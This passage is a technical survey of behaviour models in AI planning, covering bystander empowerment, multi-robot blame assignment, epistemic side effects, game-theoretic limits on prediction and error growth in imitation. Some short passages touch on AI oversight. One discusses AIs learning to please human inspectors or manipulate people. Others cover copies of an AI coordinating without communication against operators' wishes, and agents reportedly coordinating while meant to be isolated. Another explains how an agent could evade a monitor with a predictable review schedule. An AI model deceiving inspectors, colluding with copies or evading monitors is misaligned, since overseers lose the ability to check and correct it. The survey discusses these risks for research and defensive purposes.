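An assistant that protects one person's options can take away somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* by adding a bystander to a gridworld with movable boxes. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each set of abilities the assistant might have, and measured how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

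| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed him because doing so wouldn't have helped the user. Whether that counts as harm depends on the baseline. An assistant that did nothing would also have left him there, so an impact penalty with a do-nothing baseline wouldn't apply.

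Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference in the last row comes from how each assistant treats the bystander's movements. The goal-inferring assistant treats them as noise, which it can remove by freezing him. The empowering assistant already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's options, so it has less reason to stop him. If this is right, even a very crude behaviour model can protect a bystander, and an objective meant to avoid forecasting people still depends on such a model.

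Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowering assistant had reduced the bystander's. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. Nobody knows how much weight each person should get, and with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what each of them can do. The simulated people planned their routes in a fixed way, so a bystander never learned to keep away from the assistant.

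### Dividing blame among robots

Several robots can cause a side effect together even if none would cause it alone. One robot carrying a large shelf through a warehouse corridor leaves room for workers to pass, but three may block the corridor. Avoiding this by forecasting would require each robot to predict what all the others will do. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) instead describes a central monitor that divides the joint penalty into a separate penalty for each robot.

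Each robot first plans its own task as if the others weren't there. The monitor works out the penalty for all the plans together. For each robot, it then finds the lowest penalty that would have been possible if that robot had, for example, carried a different shelf. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formulas are:

b = ½ × (worst possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty this robot could have achieved)

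blame = current penalty × b / sum of b for all robots

Suppose two robots with large shelves and one with a small shelf are in a corridor. The current penalty is 6, and the worst possible is 8. Either robot with a large shelf could have reduced the penalty to 4 by carrying a small one, but the third robot couldn't have reduced it. Their values of b are 5, 5 and 4, so they get penalties of about 2.1, 2.1 and 1.7. The third robot is therefore penalised almost as much as the others, although it could have done nothing to help.

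Finally, each robot plans again, with its task as the first priority and reducing its share of the blame as the second. In simulations of underwater sampling, a kitchen and a warehouse, with up to 100 robots, this method reduced side effects more than two others, including a version of the considerate reward adapted for robots that act at the same time. In a test with two real robots, 10% of the states they passed through involved a side effect, compared with 40% when they ignored side effects and 47% with the adapted considerate reward.

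The robots no longer have to predict each other's actions, but the monitor needs all their plans and a definition of what counts as a side effect. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the monitor gets the penalty function from its designers or from human feedback, and that no robot's movements or task rewards depend on what the others do. These assumptions can hold in a warehouse where one company runs every robot, but a monitor in a family home can't look up what the family plans to do.

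The initial division of blame also applies only to the robots' original plans. When the robots change course, they may cause new side effects, so Rustagi and Saisubramanian train a model to estimate penalties for situations that haven't come up yet. Their method therefore still needs prediction, though of harm instead of behaviour.

### Changes to what people know

An epistemic side effect is a change to what someone knows or believes that the AI's task didn't require. A robot can cause one without damaging anything, by putting an object where people don't expect it, so that they no longer know where it is. McIlraith (2023), in a talk called *Epistemic Side Effects*, gives the example of eating a chocolate cake that somebody else still expects to have after dinner. She argues that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs, which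 makes the damage harder to predict and detect.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the considerate reward to cover some of these cases. It replaces V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is everything the person has observed. The same kitchen can then be worth less to someone who is mistaken about where things are.

In one test, a robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right, and cooks a meal. A person then comes in to get either utensils or dishes. She can't see inside closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did.

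- An ordinary robot puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. This costs the person 7 extra steps if she wants the dishes, and if she checks only one cupboard, she never finds them.
- A robot that assumes she can see everything puts it all in the right-hand cupboard, which is closer for her. This costs her 1 extra step if she wants the utensils.
- A robot that takes account of what she has observed puts everything back where it was. This costs the robot 4 points and the person nothing.

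The robot's plan worked even though the robot didn't know that the person might check only one cupboard, because returning things to where people expect them works for people with many different habits. In this case, the objective needs less prediction.

Other cases need more prediction. In one, the robot had to walk around a "Wet Floor" sign because knocking it over would cause the person to slip. In another, leaving a cupboard open would reveal expired food. The person would correctly believe there was food, eat it and get sick. To see the danger, the robot has to predict what she will conclude and what she will then do. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, and they consider finding another way to get them an important challenge. Their reward also doesn't penalise false beliefs directly, so a robot can mislead someone freely if this doesn't lower her expected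 reward.

### Asking first

The most direct way to avoid predicting a person's wishes is to ask her, but this takes her time and attention. Suppose a robot estimates a 5% chance that she would mind it moving some papers, and that if she did, the harm would be equivalent to losing 40 minutes. The expected harm is 2 minutes, so a question that takes her 30 seconds is worth asking. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is 24 seconds and the question isn't worth asking. A robot that asked about 100 objects a day at that 1% chance would take up 50 minutes of her time to prevent 40 minutes of expected harm.

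So a robot that asks selectively still has to predict what she would mind. It can save time by asking a general question, such as whether it may tidy the desk, but she may say yes without thinking of the papers. Bussmann and colleagues mention the expense of keeping people involved as a drawback of learning their values from them.

The robot also has to predict what its actions will do before it can ask about them. If it doesn't foresee that an open door will let in the wind and break a vase, it will ask only whether it may open the door. Asking also doesn't protect people who aren't asked, such as the bystanders studied by Yang and colleagues. And some decisions can't wait for an answer, such as what to do when a vase starts to fall.

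Asking is therefore most useful for rare decisions with serious or permanent effects, when the robot can describe those effects and has time to wait.

### The danger of modelling people at all

A person's approval means less if the AI can predict how to get it. Kumar and Garrabrant make this point as part of a broader argument in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They ask safety researchers to put more effort into AI designs that contain no models of people.

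The main concern is whether people can independently check an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good to them but isn't.

Passing inspection can become much weaker evidence that a design is good if the AI learns to please the inspectors. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good and every good design passes. If 10% of the bad ones also pass, a design that passes has a 91% chance of being good. If the AI has learned to please the inspectors and 80% of its bad designs pass, the chance is only 56%. These figures are invented, but test scores become less informative in the same way when students study past papers instead of the subject.

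Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an AI with an accurate model of what people want could do exceptional harm if a programming error made it pursue the opposite. A good psychological model would also help an AI manipulate people or hide what it was doing. If the AI cares about people's values, others could threaten those people to influence it. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. It might also develop goals of its own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think models of people add only a little to that risk.

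Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider the case decisive, and they give several replies to it. It is hard to tell an AI what to do in a complex setting without using information about people. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it, and a transit system has to suit its passengers. AIs that model people may also do better at many tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant add that the definition of an impact penalty doesn't require a model of people, but that these penalties make most sense for AIs that act in the real world, which will probably need one.

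One proposal was to train AIs in randomly generated virtual worlds, where they would be less likely to develop models of people than if they learned from human text and video. Developers have since trained the leading AIs on human text and video, so the practical question for those AIs is how to limit their use of these models.

The argument still matters for more specialised systems, and it conflicts with Alamdari and colleagues' improvement. Their AI cleaned up the peanuts because it modelled the next cook. An AI that considered only its own abilities would have less information about people to misuse, but would have left her unable to cook. For a household robot, a simple behaviour model may be a reasonable compromise. Knowing that people usually walk in straight lines helps the robot avoid them and is almost useless for manipulating them.

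## Whether others change their behaviour in response to the AI

A drone that predicts people will walk in straight lines does well partly because nobody has a reason to prove it wrong. But if a shoplifter works out which door a security robot predicts he will use, he will use the other one. How far a planner can rely on a behaviour model depends on whether people have a reason to act against its predictions. Game theorists have studied cases where they do for decades, and some of their results imply that no behaviour model, simple or rich, is enough.

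### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each put down a coin every day. If the coins match, Ben gives Ann a dollar; otherwise, Ann gives Ben a dollar. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. This game has one, in which both players play heads half the time. In this equilibrium, Ann can predict how likely Ben is to play heads, though not which side he will play next.

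In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young changed the prizes. If both coins show heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann's coin shows heads and Ben's shows tails, she buys him a coke, and if hers shows tails and his shows heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like each prize but not how much the other does.

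Suppose Ben has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is due next. Ann forecasts tails, so she will certainly play tails. But if Ben forecasts well, he expects this and plays heads. Her forecast fails because she was going to act on it, and her past play had shown Ben how she would act.

The two of them can both forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. A perfectly rational player randomises only when both coins are worth exactly the same to him. Suppose Ben values a coke at 1 and chips at 2, while buying an ice cream costs him 2 and buying a milkshake costs him 3. If he thinks Ann will play heads with probability p, his two options are worth:

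heads: −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p

tails: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

These are equal only if p is exactly 0.625. He is certain to play heads at 0.62 and tails at 0.63. His forecast depends on what he has seen, and after ten days there are only about a million possible histories, so there are at most about a million possible forecasts. But the value of p at which he switches depends on his tastes, which could be any numbers within a range, so the chance that it exactly equals one of those forecasts is zero.

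This version of the argument assumes that the players think only about the next round. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead and might use elaborate conditional strategies. It assumes that:

- Two players repeatedly play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium has both players randomising over all their actions.
- Before the first round, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range, and each player sees only their own payoffs.
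- Both players are perfectly rational.
- They learn about each other only from visible actions, but they may use any learning rule and start with any beliefs.

Under these conditions, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to an equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between its forecast probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero, so a player who makes only occasional bad forecasts still counts as learning.

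### What the theorem leaves open

An outside observer may be able to forecast what the players cannot. Suppose Ann and Ben go back to playing for dollars, and each assumes that the other plays heads with some fixed probability, which they estimate from how often the other has played heads so far. To start, Ann imagines she has already seen 1.5 heads and 1 tail from Ben, and he imagines 1 head and 1.5 tails from her.

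| Day | Ann's forecast that Ben plays heads | Ben plays | Ben's forecast that Ann plays heads | Ann plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Heads | 40% | Heads |
| 2 | 71% | Tails | 57% | Heads |
| 3 | 56% | Tails | 67% | Heads |
| 4 | 45% | Tails | 73% | Tails |
| 5 | 38% | Tails | 62% | Tails |
| 6 | 33% | Tails | 53% | Tails |
| 7 | 29% | Heads | 47% | Tails |

Neither player randomises, but both keep forecasting an intermediate probability of heads. Foster and Young note that under this learning rule, each player's share of heads still approaches 50% over many days. So a company that only needs the total number of heads could forecast it well.

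The theorem also depends on perfect rationality. *Belief Learning*, a survey article, reports that if players only nearly optimise, a variant of the same rule does converge to approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game. A noisy-rational player nearly optimises in this sense. With β = 5 and a forecast of 62%, Ben would play heads about 55% of the time instead of always. His probabilities change gradually with his forecast, so Ann can learn them. A slightly inconsistent person may therefore be easier to forecast than a perfect reasoner.

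The theorem also doesn't measure how much worse a planner does when its forecast fails. Ann can toss her coin and match Ben half the time, however well he predicts her. A security robot with two doors to watch can do the same. In a game of pure conflict, a planner can often choose at random instead of forecasting and still guarantee a modest result.

### A grain of truth

In the model in Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), players start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If each player gives the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small (a condition known as a grain of truth), they all learn to predict how the game will go.

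A small example shows why a tiny probability is enough. Suppose a planner lists many strategies that another player might be using, none of which involves chance, and gives the true one a prior of 1 in 1,000. Each time the player does something the planner gave less than a 50% chance, the planner rules out strategies that held more than half of the remaining probability. It can make at most nine such mistakes, because a tenth would leave less than 1/1,000 of the original probability, and the true strategy, which is never ruled out, accounts for that much. The planner in the letterbox example had no such limit on its mistakes because it gave the person's real goal a probability of zero.

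If the players also choose the best replies to their beliefs, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. But *Belief Learning* points out that their forecasts become accurate only for the course that play takes. A player's forecast of how the other would respond to a different move may stay badly wrong forever, because nobody makes that move. This matters for planners because they choose an action by comparing it with others they won't take. An impact penalty with a do-nothing baseline depends on a forecast of what would happen if the AI did nothing, and a grain of truth doesn't guarantee that this forecast is accurate when the AI acts instead.

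### Why the grain is hard to get

A planner can't give every possible strategy some probability. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent who plays heads when the rule gives heads a probability of 50% or less, and tails otherwise. The rule's forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points every time. The planner therefore has to leave some strategies out, and its opponent's best strategy may be one of them.

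*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses, which is called having a "grain of truth". But if the players also allow for "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider possible.

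Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this problem is widespread. He considered lists of strategies that don't presuppose an equilibrium. Such a list treats both players alike, includes trivial variations of each strategy in it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, and includes some strategies that never randomise. An example is the list of all strategies that remember at most the last five rounds.

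For many games, a player can't both learn to predict every strategy on such a list and find a best reply on the list. In matching pennies, suppose Ann's best reply to her beliefs is some fixed plan on the list. Another strategy on the list beats that plan in every round. Ann would choose the plan only if she were so sure Ben wasn't using that strategy that she couldn't learn to predict him if he were. With the five-round list, each player's best reply needs more than five rounds of memory, so each chooses a strategy that the other had ruled out.

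Richer behaviour models don't solve this, because a planner that uses a richer model well becomes harder for others to model. Young (2008), in *Understanding Strategic Learning through Game Theory and Agent-Based Modeling*, observes that each player's learning complicates what everyone else has to learn. If two AI developers each upgraded their planner to predict the other's, they would face this problem again after every upgrade.

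In the 1996 working version of his paper, Nachbar claims only that nobody can rule out a failure of prediction, not that failure is likely. His result applies to games of conflict and also to Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. People who already share a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, can predict each other perfectly well. But people can't rely on caution and learning alone to produce such a convention.

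### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues looked for a list that contains every strategy a computer could follow and also the best replies to beliefs about that list. The obstacle is that a program that can predict its own move can also do the opposite, for example by playing tails whenever it predicts that it will play heads.

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

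The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and the rules allow random answers in that case. In matching pennies, the oracle can similarly keep each player's two options equal in value, so that both players are willing to randomise and both forecast correctly.

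Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the 2016 paper didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one for players who know which game they are playing, and explain that it doesn't contradict the impossibility results because it doesn't meet their assumptions. Nachbar's result requires a fixed plan that roughly matches each randomising strategy, but some strategies on the oracle's list have no such plan. Foster and Young's result requires chance to alter the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, which the oracle's framework doesn't allow.

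If the players don't know the game, Bayesian learners can get stuck even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. Each believes that departing from this routine would probably mean zero reward forever, so they never experiment and never find out that they could do better. To fix this, they use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. Players who do this explore enough to come close to equilibrium eventually.

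Nobody could run this method on a robot, because no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can produce a series of improving approximations, but it can't determine when an answer has become reliable. To produce these approximations, Leike and colleagues search a growing tree of partial oracles, which requires simulating more and more programs to check each one. They call their results "purely theoretical". The method also relies on all the players consulting the same oracle to make their forecasts fit together, which a robot and a pedestrian can't do.

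Even with an oracle, accurate forecasts do not guarantee good outcomes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two Thompson samplers may not end up cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, since always defecting is also an equilibrium. They could learn to predict each other accurately and still both keep defecting.

### Agents that predict themselves

An interactive POMDP models agents' beliefs about one another's beliefs only to a finite depth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, avoid this limit by having an agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Unlike an ordinary planner, this agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so evidence about its own behaviour can also be evidence about agents that resemble it.

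The difference shows when two copies of one AI play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects). An ordinary planner defects, because defecting scores better whatever the copy does. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe treats its own choice as evidence about what the copy will choose. If it assigns probability q to the copy making the same choice, its expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

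Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. If AIs reason this way, copies could coordinate without communicating, including on things their operators don't want.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents have a grain of truth, they settle into a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs about itself and the others. To guarantee the grain of truth, they again use reflective oracles, along with a prior over every computable universe that favours simpler ones. An engineer couldn't build such an agent, but it could serve as a standard for judging real systems. A practical version that needs little computation would be a planner that uses its own policy to predict what a copy of itself will do. That policy would be a poor model of a person, just as a robot's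 own preferences were a poor guide to what a cat wants.

### People who notice the machine

People can react to a robot without trying to outwit it. A planner can handle a simple reaction by making its forecast depend on its own plan. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, did this for driving. Their car assumes that the human driver will choose the best response to what it does over the next few moments:

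best plan = the plan u that maximises R(u, h(u))

Here R is the car's reward and h(u) is the driver's predicted response to plan u. The car predicts this response using a reward function for human drivers that the researchers estimated from recorded driving.

A car that assumes other drivers will keep a constant velocity may wait a long time for a gap. A car that predicts how drivers will react to it can move in front of someone, expecting them to slow down. One such car also found less obvious tactics, such as backing up slightly at a junction to encourage the other driver to go first. In a driving simulator, ten people generally responded to the car as planned.

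This is good evidence that reactions can be predicted over a few seconds. But the model assumes that the car acts first and the driver only responds, without considering that the car is counting on them to brake. After meeting many such cars, drivers might learn to hold their speed and make the car back off, and a short experiment can't show whether they would.

People seem to behave fairly normally when they first encounter a driverless car. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume to make the car look empty, then observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. These encounters went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. This result supports using ordinary traffic data to forecast how people behave around a new machine, but it doesn't show how they will behave after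 many encounters with a car that always stops.

Experiments with money suggest that some people will take advantage of an AI. In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played games such as the prisoner's dilemma with either a human or an AI partner. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated with it less, so the difference came from their greater willingness to exploit it. An AI planner that learned from how people treat a cooperative human would overestimate how well people would treat the AI.

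The size of this effect may depend on the country where the planner is used. *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared people in the United States and Japan. The Americans exploited a cooperative machine more than a cooperative human, while the Japanese participants treated the two similarly. These games were played for small sums, and people who exploit a machine in them might not do so when it is physically dangerous, such as by stepping in front of a moving self-driving car.

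### AI agents that predict one another

The theorems apply more naturally to language-model agents, which can meet thousands of times and may be able to analyse each other's records in detail. But an agent that can forecast another's moves may not use the forecast. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play simple games for ten rounds. GPT-4 did badly in Battle of the Sexes against a partner who alternated between the two options, because it kept choosing its own preferred option. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's moves, it predicted them correctly after a few rounds. It did better in the game when they told it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

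GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models. The result still shows that predicting another agent and choosing well given that prediction are separate abilities, and a planner needs both. In this case, GPT-4 only needed to be told to predict the other agent's move before choosing its own.

Groups of agents can also behave in ways that tests of single agents don't reveal. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired up agents from a population and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent could remember only its own recent games, but the whole population still settled on one name. Some names won more often than others, even when agents tested alone showed no preference between them. A small group of agents that always used another name could switch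 the population to it.

A planner that forecasts each agent from that agent's behaviour alone would miss this. It might correctly find that every agent is equally likely to pick either name at the start, but the agents' choices soon depend on each other, so the errors don't cancel out across the population the way they do for households that decide independently when to do laundry.

Similar problems can arise outside experiments. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated and coordinated. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation can control. They distinguish agents run by one organisation, agents from several organisations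 under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. A company can test its own agents together, but on the open internet it may not know which agents its planner will have to predict.

### Which settings are strategic enough

Foster and Young's theorem matters most when each side gains by being mispredicted, which is not usually the case when a pedestrian crosses in front of a car. If the car slows down and she crosses, or she waits and the car goes first, neither would have done better by acting differently. Neither needs to randomise, and both usually benefit when the other knows what they are about to do. She can make eye contact with a driver, and a driverless car can brake early to show that it is yielding. Nachbar's result does cover some games of this kind, but traffic rules and habits give people a convention before they meet.

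Most household tasks are similar. A woman carrying a tray past a robot wants it to predict her correctly. Like the woman in the corridor, she may gradually learn that it always stops, but this doesn't make her harder to predict, and she may even walk in a straighter line.

Security, fraud detection, some kinds of bargaining and the monitoring of AI agents that may be trying to avoid detection are much closer to matching pennies. A richer model may help until the other side notices the planner's strategy, but random choices are more reliable. Suppose a monitor has time to review a tenth of an AI agent's actions. If it reviews every tenth action, an agent that discovers the schedule can misbehave unseen the rest of the time. If it gives each action an independent 10% chance of review, an agent that misbehaves ten times has about a 65% chance of having at least one of those actions reviewed,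 however well it predicts the monitor.

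## How forecasting errors grow with the length of the plan

Even if nobody reacts to the planner, a long plan depends on many forecasts in a row. Each simulated step starts from the result of the previous one, so a mistake about where someone goes at step 3 also puts them in the wrong place at step 4. The four camps disagree partly because they expect such mistakes to ruin a rollout at different speeds.

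### Multiplying small errors

Suppose a behaviour model forecasts each of a person's steps correctly with probability 0.95, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it forecasts all n steps correctly is 0.95^n.

| Length of forecast | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 86% |
| 20 steps | 36% |
| 100 steps | 0.6% |

To get 100 steps right even half the time, the model would have to be right 99.3% of the time at each step.

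Real mistakes often cluster. If a woman follows her routine on 95% of days and does something completely different on the rest, a model of her routine gets 95% of her steps right. But it gets all 20 steps right on 95% of days, rather than the 36% expected if mistakes were independent. So accuracy at each step doesn't alone determine how good a long forecast will be.

Many planners also don't need a long forecast. If a robot observes the woman after every step and only needs to predict her next three steps, each forecast has an 86% chance of being right, however long the job takes.

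### What an error can cost the planner

A forecast can be wrong without costing the planner anything, so a more useful quantity is the error in the plan's value. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits this error. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest total-variation error in the forecast of the next state. This is the share of probability that the forecast puts on the wrong states. Then:

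error in value ≤ γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

The formula comes from adding up the worst that can happen:

1. With a discount factor of γ, the most that any state can be worth is 1/(1 − γ).
2. At one step, the forecast misplaces a share ε of the probability. At worst, the planner expects the most valuable state there and gets a worthless one. This costs ε/(1 − γ), multiplied by γ because it happens one step later.
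3. The same can happen at every later step. Adding up these discounted costs multiplies the total by another 1/(1 − γ).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the third step counts too much. If the forecast misplaces another 1% of the probability at every step, the total eventually exceeds 100%. They instead track how much of the forecast still overlaps with the truth, which is at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps. This is the same multiplication as in the first table. If the planner knows the rewards exactly, their bound is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With ε = 0.01, the two bounds are:

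| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a 1% model error can't do much harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, the original bound is almost useless because it allows an error of 99 out of 100. The newer bound is still large at 50, and improving the behaviour model reduces it slowly. Halving ε to 0.005 only lowers it to 33.

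Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound would always hold, using an example with two states. In its model, the planner earns 1 point per step forever. In reality, it has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state it can never leave, where it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the planner expects 100 points and gets about 50 on average.

Nearly all of this loss occurs because the fall is permanent. If the planner could climb out after one step, it would lose about 1 point instead of 50 from the same 1% error. The lemma has to cover both cases because ε is the same whether or not a mistake is reversible.

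It also has to cover errors anywhere, including in situations the plan never reaches. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. If a robot never enters the nursery, errors in its model of what happens there therefore don't raise this average.

### Models that are wrong in harmless ways

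Suppose a robot is waiting for someone to leave the hall, and she is equally likely to go to the kitchen or the study. The robot's model predicts that she will always go to the kitchen. The total-variation error is 0.5, which is large, but the hall is empty either way. If the robot's task depends only on whether the hall is empty, the error doesn't change its plan.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise. To evaluate a plan, a planner repeatedly calculates a Bellman update, which is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of where that step leads:

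updated value of s = expected value of [r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)]

A function v gives the value of each state. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy and every v the planner will use. They can differ in every other way. If the kitchen and the study have the same v, a model that always predicts the kitchen is equivalent to the true model.

This supports the first camp, because an equivalent model may be much simpler than the truth. It also means that training a model for general accuracy can be a mistake. Grimm and colleagues prove that, of a designer's candidate models, the one that best fits the data may not be value equivalent even when another is. For example, a small model might use its few parameters to predict which room the woman enters and do worse at predicting when she leaves the hall. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware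 Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, because the simulation bounds are tight, progress has to come from changing what models learn to predict.

A planner can simplify its model less as its objective covers more. For a robot with four actions in a room with ten possible arrangements, a full model of what happens next has 360 adjustable numbers, because each of the 40 combinations of arrangement and action needs nine probabilities, and the tenth follows from the others. If the model has to give correct updates for five linearly independent value functions and every action, Grimm and colleagues' formula leaves at most 200 of those numbers free. With ten such functions, it leaves none, so only the true model meets the requirement.

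An impact penalty can easily use that many. Relative reachability requires a separate value function for each of the ten arrangements to measure how easily the robot can reach it. A behaviour model good enough for carrying a box past someone may therefore be too simple for calculating the penalty on the same job.

### Imitation over many steps

Long rollouts create another problem for a cloned behaviour model, which learned from situations that real people got into. In a rollout, the model's own predictions determine the next situation. One unrealistic action may therefore put the simulated person in a situation that no recorded person was ever in, and the model has no examples of what to do there.

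Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. If the clone makes a mistake with probability ε in situations from the recordings, and each step costs at most 1, then over T steps it costs at most T²ε more than the person it imitates. How close it comes to that limit depends on whether it can recover. With ε = 0.01, the expected number of mistakes is:

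| Steps | Clone recovers immediately | Clone never recovers | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Making the task five times longer multiplies the mistakes by five if the clone recovers and by about nineteen if it doesn't.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The clone acts, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and the clone trains on the expanded data. If no single mistake adds more than u to the total loss, a clone with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself loses at most uTε more than the expert over T steps. This extra loss grows only in proportion to T if an expert could get back on course within a few steps, because u stays small. But u can be as large as T when a mistake is permanent,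 so the loss can again grow quadratically. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) confirms that asking the expert doesn't help in the worst case.

DAgger is also awkward for modelling people, because the designer would have to ask them what they would do in simulated situations they have never been in, and their answers might not match what they would really do.

Later work is more encouraging for some problems. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the clone more when it gave the recorded action a lower probability. They showed that if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and the clone applies one rule throughout, the clone's shortfall in reward grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, for a given number of recordings. If the total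 reward has a fixed limit, the shortfall needn't grow with length at all. Their results from experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this analysis.

Foster and colleagues found that when demonstrators' behaviour varies at random, quadratic growth in error is still unavoidable in general, though it can be avoided when mistakes are recoverable. People's behaviour usually does vary this way, at least as far as a robot can tell. The main results also assume that the clone could have learned the demonstrator's real policy, which isn't true if its model leaves out the letterbox.

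Movement may be harder to imitate than choices from a short list. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when actions are continuous, such as how sharply to turn a wheel, the error of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out by themselves, because the demonstrations may fit two different systems and the corrections that steady one can destabilise the other. In a simulation built to show this, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy.

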